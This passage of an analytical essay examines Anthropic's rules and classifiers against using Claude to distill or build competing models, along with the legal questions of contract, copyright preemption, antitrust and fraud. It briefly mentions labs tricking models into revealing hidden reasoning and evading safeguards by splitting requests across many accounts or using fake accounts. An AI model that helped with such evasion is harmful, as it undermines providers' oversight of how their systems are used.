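The third argument is that labs would have less reason to invest in better models if rivals could cheaply get the benefit of Anthropic's spending on Claude. But a rival that uses the API normally pays Anthropic's price for each answer, and Lambert has little sympathy for labs that want governments to act against such customers. He suspects that Chinese labs use a more intrusive method, tricking models into revealing their hidden reasoning, but says Anthropic has disclosed too little for outsiders to know.

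Anthropic relied on a fourth argument for the Fable 5 safeguards, that it might speed up other developers whose systems could pose the same risks as its own without comparable protections. The concern applies to help with training infrastructure as well as distillation, even if the rival copies nothing. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

The least careful developers are also the most likely to get around the restriction. Anthropic conceded that users can probe visible safeguards. A determined lab can split a project into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over many accounts, while an honest university group accepts the refusal. The safeguard could still be worthwhile, because evasion takes time and money, and Anthropic now charges for failed attempts. But it will also slow honest developers, possibly more than the ones Anthropic worries about.

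### The case against

Many critics think the restriction concentrates power. Anthropic can use its best model to build the next one while denying everyone else the same help, so its lead may grow with each generation. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote on X that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall. Lambert argued that no private company will end up in sole control of such a powerful technology, and that an open ecosystem is safer.

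Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, proposed reversing the rule. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could use it for that purpose. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing (Fortune, 2026).

That doesn't follow. A second-place laboratory could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier, and the leader's human researchers would presumably keep working. Howard's plan would probably narrow the gap between laboratories, but it could also speed up the ones Anthropic considers careless. Still, he identified a real weakness in Anthropic's position. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, slowing everyone except the leader is an odd way to reduce it. Anthropic has to argue that its progress is safer than its rivals', and they have no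 reason to accept that.

Critics also expect open research to suffer. Few people build pretraining pipelines, but Lambert pointed out that some of those who do are helping the public understand AI outside a handful of companies. Safety researchers also sometimes need to train models, for instance to see when in training an unwanted behavior appears. Anthropic answered that its classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Even if so, a university team that trains a language model from scratch for others to study is doing the kind of work the classifiers are meant to detect. Because the fallback is visible, the team at least knows when to use another model.

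Another complaint is that Anthropic trained Claude on other people's work but won't let others train rival models on Claude's output. It trained Fable 5 on public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, though it does not say whose models. Most people who wrote the public text never agreed to help build Claude.

Anthropic could reply that its customers accept a contract, whereas people who publish web pages usually don't impose one. It also says its web crawler obeys the standard instructions that site owners use to keep crawlers out. On this view, Anthropic asks others to respect its refusal just as it respects theirs. But site owners have to know about crawlers and opt out, while Anthropic's customers have to accept its refusal before they can use Claude. The complaint is a good reason to doubt that the arrangement is fair, but it doesn't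 answer the safety arguments, because it doesn't show that distillation is safe.

### Why should the rule depend on competition?

The safety arguments seem to support a broader ban than Anthropic's. If models trained on Claude's outputs are dangerous because they lack safeguards and Anthropic can't monitor them, the danger should apply to all such models. But the competition clause for businesses forbids only competing ones.

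Suppose Google trains a general assistant on Claude's answers, with its own classifiers and a team that watches for misuse. A small chemical company trains a model to plan syntheses, with no safeguards, and uses it only in its own laboratory. Google would clearly breach the clause. The chemical company might well not be competing with Anthropic, even though its model could be more dangerous than Google's.

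The best reply is that most of the models Anthropic permits are too narrow to do much harm. A classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative can't explain how to make a pathogen, because it can only output a label. Models that can do serious harm tend to be general ones that write, reason and program, and these are also the most likely to compete with Claude. Competition with Claude would then be a rough test for danger. It is also easier to apply than a direct test of danger, since a customer usually knows what it intends to sell but may not know how to assess a model's risks.

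This is a good defence of letting shops train sentiment classifiers, which Anthropic's help-centre article allows. It works less well for specialised models like the chemical company's, which are narrow but can still be harmful. Anthropic's Usage Policy covers some of these cases by forbidding work on weapons and requiring authorization to train any model on outputs. But those rules apply whether or not the customer competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic can apparently regulate danger without asking about competition.

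The reply also can't explain the ban on competing products that contain no new model. A start-up that uses Claude to write a rival code editor creates no unmonitored copy of Claude and does not speed up frontier research. Anthropic's interest in preventing this is commercial. A rule designed only for safety would depend on what a model can do and how its owner controls it, so it would allow the code editor. It might also allow a careful rival to train on Claude's outputs.

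The Fable 5 classifiers were at first closer to such a rule, because they screened requests by subject rather than by who would profit. But Anthropic called them "competitive use safeguards" elsewhere in the system card, and its developer guide now defines the category in terms of competing models. Mowshowitz is probably right that the motives are mixed. Fortune also reported that Anthropic kept the downgrades after its apology partly because its terms forbid using Claude to create competing models.

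## Whether the clauses would hold up in court

Courts have had little chance to test terms like Anthropic's. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reported that no AI developer had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order, although users regularly broke them. In August 2026, *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, still treated a suit by Anthropic as hypothetical. The public might not learn of a claim, because Anthropic's Commercial Terms send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private.

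Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce such terms. Developers probably own no copyright in their models' output, so restricting copying of it by contract would create a right that copyright law does not grant. They consider bans on competition especially weak. However, they quote Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms, and the current business terms avoid some of their objections.

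The contract is probably valid. Users have to accept Anthropic's terms to open an account, and US courts routinely enforce agreements made that way. The doubts are about what Anthropic can demand in such a contract, and they mostly arise under American law, which covers customers outside Europe. Business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom contract under Irish law.

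### Who owns Claude's answers

Under section B of the Commercial Terms, customers own their outputs, and Anthropic assigns them its rights in those outputs, "if any". Anthropic may have none to assign, because American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office generally doesn't count typing a prompt as authorship, and compares it to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. A customer who substantially rewrites Claude's answer may own a copyright in their own contribution, but Anthropic wouldn't.

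Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs to the customer "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". It could therefore argue that a customer who trains a rival model never received those rights and is infringing Anthropic's copyright. This argument works only if Anthropic had a copyright in the outputs. The contract also states that the customer owns its outputs, in a clause two sentences earlier that doesn't include the compliance condition.

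Henderson and Lemley doubt that Claude's weights qualify for copyright either, because an automated process sets them. Someone who trains a model on Claude's answers also never copies the weights. Anthropic could argue that the answers derive from Claude's training data, but it owns little of that data, and copyright owners make much the same argument against AI companies.

ROSS Intelligence used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

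The ruling would help Anthropic only if it owned the copyright in Claude's answers, which, unlike Westlaw's summaries, weren't written by people. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court also distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The court's decisions don't bind courts in California. Anthropic might not want a broader ruling, because it relies on fair use to defend its own training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge accepted that defence for training on books, and Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims about pirated copies.

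### When copyright law overrides a contract

Without a copyright, Anthropic would have to sue for breach of contract. Contracts come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright claims. This can happen even if the material has no copyright. Otherwise, companies could use contracts to restrict material that Congress left free for everyone to use.

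Under Section 301 of the Copyright Act, a court first asks whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, which text and code are. It then asks whether the claim protects a right equivalent to copyright, such as control over copying. The claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

American courts disagree about whether copyright law blocks claims for breach of a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that it generally doesn't, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. The Second Circuit was less willing to accept this reasoning in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which publishes song lyrics it doesn't own, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court rejected the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control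 copying.

Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost the same as Genius's situation. One difference is that Genius's website was free, while Anthropic's API customers pay. Courts are more willing to enforce a promise to pay, but if a distiller has paid its bills, Anthropic would be suing over a different promise.

A contract can pass this test and still fail if enforcing it would frustrate the aims of copyright law. X, the social media company, lost on that ground in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". X wanted to decide who could copy its users' posts, though it didn't own them. Its terms would also have prevented people from relying on fair use and restricted material that nobody can own, such as user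 names.

Anthropic is in a similar position, since it gives customers ownership of Claude's outputs and then restricts what they may do with them. But Alsup said he was not concerned with contracts that sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. A start-up that clicked through Anthropic's standard terms could use his reasoning more easily than a large company that had bargained over its contract. His ruling also doesn't bind other judges, and the parties settled in 2025 before any appeal.

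The wording of section D.4 may help Anthropic because it restricts the purpose for which a customer accesses Claude, whereas Henderson and Lemley mostly discuss restrictions on what customers do with outputs. A start-up that asks Claude to find bugs in a coding tool that competes with Claude, then fixes them by hand, has broken D.4 without copying anything Claude wrote. A court would struggle to call Anthropic's claim against it a copyright claim. Training a model on a million of Claude's answers, however, involves a lot of copying. Preemption could therefore defeat the ban on distillation, which has the better safety argument, and leave intact the ban on competing products, which is mainly commercial.

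Courts have similarly split over bans on reverse engineering, like the one in part (b) of the clause. The Federal Circuit enforced such a ban in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), while the Fifth Circuit refused to in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988). It is also unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, because a student model doesn't reveal how its teacher works.

### Anthropic's own case for preemption

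Anthropic argued for broad preemption when it was accused of breaking a website's terms. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's bots had copied users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

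Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in March 2026. She found that Reddit's claims rested partly on "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). Section D.4 also restricts the purpose of access, so Anthropic could use her reasoning against a distiller.

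Thompson's ruling would be a limited precedent. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) points out that he decided only where the case belongs, and that federal judges must reject jurisdiction if they have any doubt. Anthropic could still raise preemption as a defence, and did so before a state judge on 12 August. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's argument that its terms protect users' privacy, but didn't indicate how he would rule. Anthropic's competition clause has no comparable privacy purpose.

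That same month, however, a federal judge in New York dismissed as preempted Reddit's state-law claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment against the AI search company Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026).

Anthropic's interests therefore conflict. Defeating Reddit on preemption would give distillers a stronger defence against Anthropic's own terms, while losing would make those terms harder to challenge but let more websites sue it for scraping. If it loses, Anthropic could still argue against preemption in a case of its own, because courts generally hold a party to an earlier argument only if the party won with it. Henderson and Lemley think such conflicts may explain why AI companies have been reluctant to sue over their terms.

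### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract binds only the parties to it, a rule called privity. If someone posts conversations with Claude online and a laboratory trains on them, the laboratory hasn't broken any promise to Anthropic. A copyright owner could sue the laboratory even without a contract, but Anthropic probably doesn't own the copyright in those conversations.

Henderson and Lemley argue that even a customer who runs prompts on a rival's behalf might be safe, because AI developers generally let customers share outputs. That customer is less safe under Anthropic's terms, because part (c) of its clause for businesses also covers data vendors that supply a rival laboratory. A hobbyist who posts a funny conversation probably wouldn't be in breach, even if a laboratory later trained on it.

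Anthropic might also sue a laboratory for inducing a vendor to break its contract. It would need evidence that the laboratory knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it. That evidence would be easier to find if the laboratory had commissioned the data than if it had bought a ready-made collection. But X made this kind of claim against Bright Data, and Alsup held that copyright law preempted it where it concerned scraping and selling data.

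The ban may also be hard to enforce after a customer leaves. Section I.4 lists the parts of the contract that survive termination, and section D isn't among them. Suppose a company saves Claude's answers for customer service, closes its account, and a year later trains a rival model on them. It could argue that it didn't access Claude to build a competitor and that the ban no longer binds it. Anthropic would reply that the list also covers any provision that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", but it would have to convince an arbitrator or judge that the ban qualifies.

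### Competition law

A company can usually refuse to sell to a competitor. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a data company that had collected public LinkedIn profiles argued that LinkedIn was breaking antitrust law by denying it access. A district court rejected the argument in 2020. Courts are more suspicious when a company sells on the condition that the customer doesn't compete with it.

In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that LinkedIn gave developers access to its API only if they promised not to build competing products. The judge allowed the monopolization claims to proceed, but noted that the actual agreements might not contain such a promise. Anthropic's clause is milder than the alleged one because customers can compete with Anthropic as long as they don't use Claude to do it.

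California law governs most of Anthropic's business contracts. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful business, so employers in California generally can't stop former staff from joining a rival. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that restraints between businesses aren't automatically void. Courts must apply the "rule of reason", which means asking whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps.

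A start-up would therefore have to prove harm to competition in a particular market, and losing its access to Claude wouldn't be enough. Anthropic could answer that the start-up can use other companies' models, including open-weight ones, and that without the clause it would sell Claude less widely. The start-up's best reply would be that OpenAI and Google also forbid customers to develop competing models, so a new laboratory may be unable to use any leading closed model to develop its own.

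Anthropic probably has the better argument as long as it faces several strong competitors. Its argument would weaken if Claude pulled far ahead of them, or if the start-up wanted to build an ordinary product, such as a code editor, that draws little on Anthropic's investment in Claude.

Even a victory might not be worth much to the start-up, because Anthropic could still drop it as a customer on 30 days' notice.

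### Access by fraud

Anthropic has a much stronger case against a laboratory that uses fake accounts, as it says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did, than against a paying customer who breaks the competition clause. Its claims against such a laboratory would concern deception, so they are less likely to look like copyright claims. Thompson relied partly on this difference in the Reddit case, because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards and misrepresented what its bots did.

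The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer without authorization. The Supreme Court has held that people don't violate it merely by misusing access they were given, so a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's outputs has probably not broken this law. But courts have accepted claims against companies that kept using a website after it revoked their access. A lab that opens new accounts after Anthropic bans it would be in much the same position. Anthropic would also have to show at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating an intrusion counts.

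Anthropic could also sue under trade secret law, which lets companies study a product they acquired fairly but bars them from obtaining secrets by improper means such as misrepresentation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could argue that harvesting millions of Claude's answers is similar. It would still have to show that the answers reveal a secret, and no court has yet accepted that argument.

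The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, looks less useful. In Reddit's New York case, the judge held that bot-detection systems can count as such locks, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). But those systems protected posts written by people, while Anthropic's systems protect Claude's answers, which probably have no copyright.

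Anthropic's best legal claims are against the laboratories it accuses of fraud, but those laboratories are in China, where it would struggle to enforce an American judgment.

### What Anthropic could win

Anthropic's contract limits it to recovering little money from an ordinary customer. Section L.3 excludes lost profits and revenue, and caps each side's damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a start-up paid $200,000 for Claude over a year and used it to build a product that cost Anthropic $20 million in sales, Anthropic couldn't claim the lost sales and could recover at most $200,000 for any other loss. Any other loss would be hard to prove, because the start-up paid for every answer it received. X's contract claim failed partly because X couldn't show harm from the access itself.

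The cap on damages applies only as far as the law allows. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can for a simple breach. A laboratory that committed fraud by lying to open its accounts might therefore be unable to rely on the cap.

Section J.3 lets either side seek equitable relief, mainly a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anthropic could ask a judge to order a customer to stop using Claude to develop a rival model. The damages cap wouldn't apply to such an order, and Anthropic might cite the cap as evidence that money can't repair the harm. An order to delete a finished model would be much harder to get. The judge would have to decide how much of the model came from Claude, and the customer could raise the same objections about preemption and competition.

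Anthropic can suspend an account without a court order, and under section I.3 it isn't liable for losses that a suspension causes. If Anthropic suspends a customer wrongly, the customer may lose weeks of work with little chance of compensation. A customer that depends on Claude therefore has good reason to obey the competition clause even if its lawyers think a court would refuse to enforce it.
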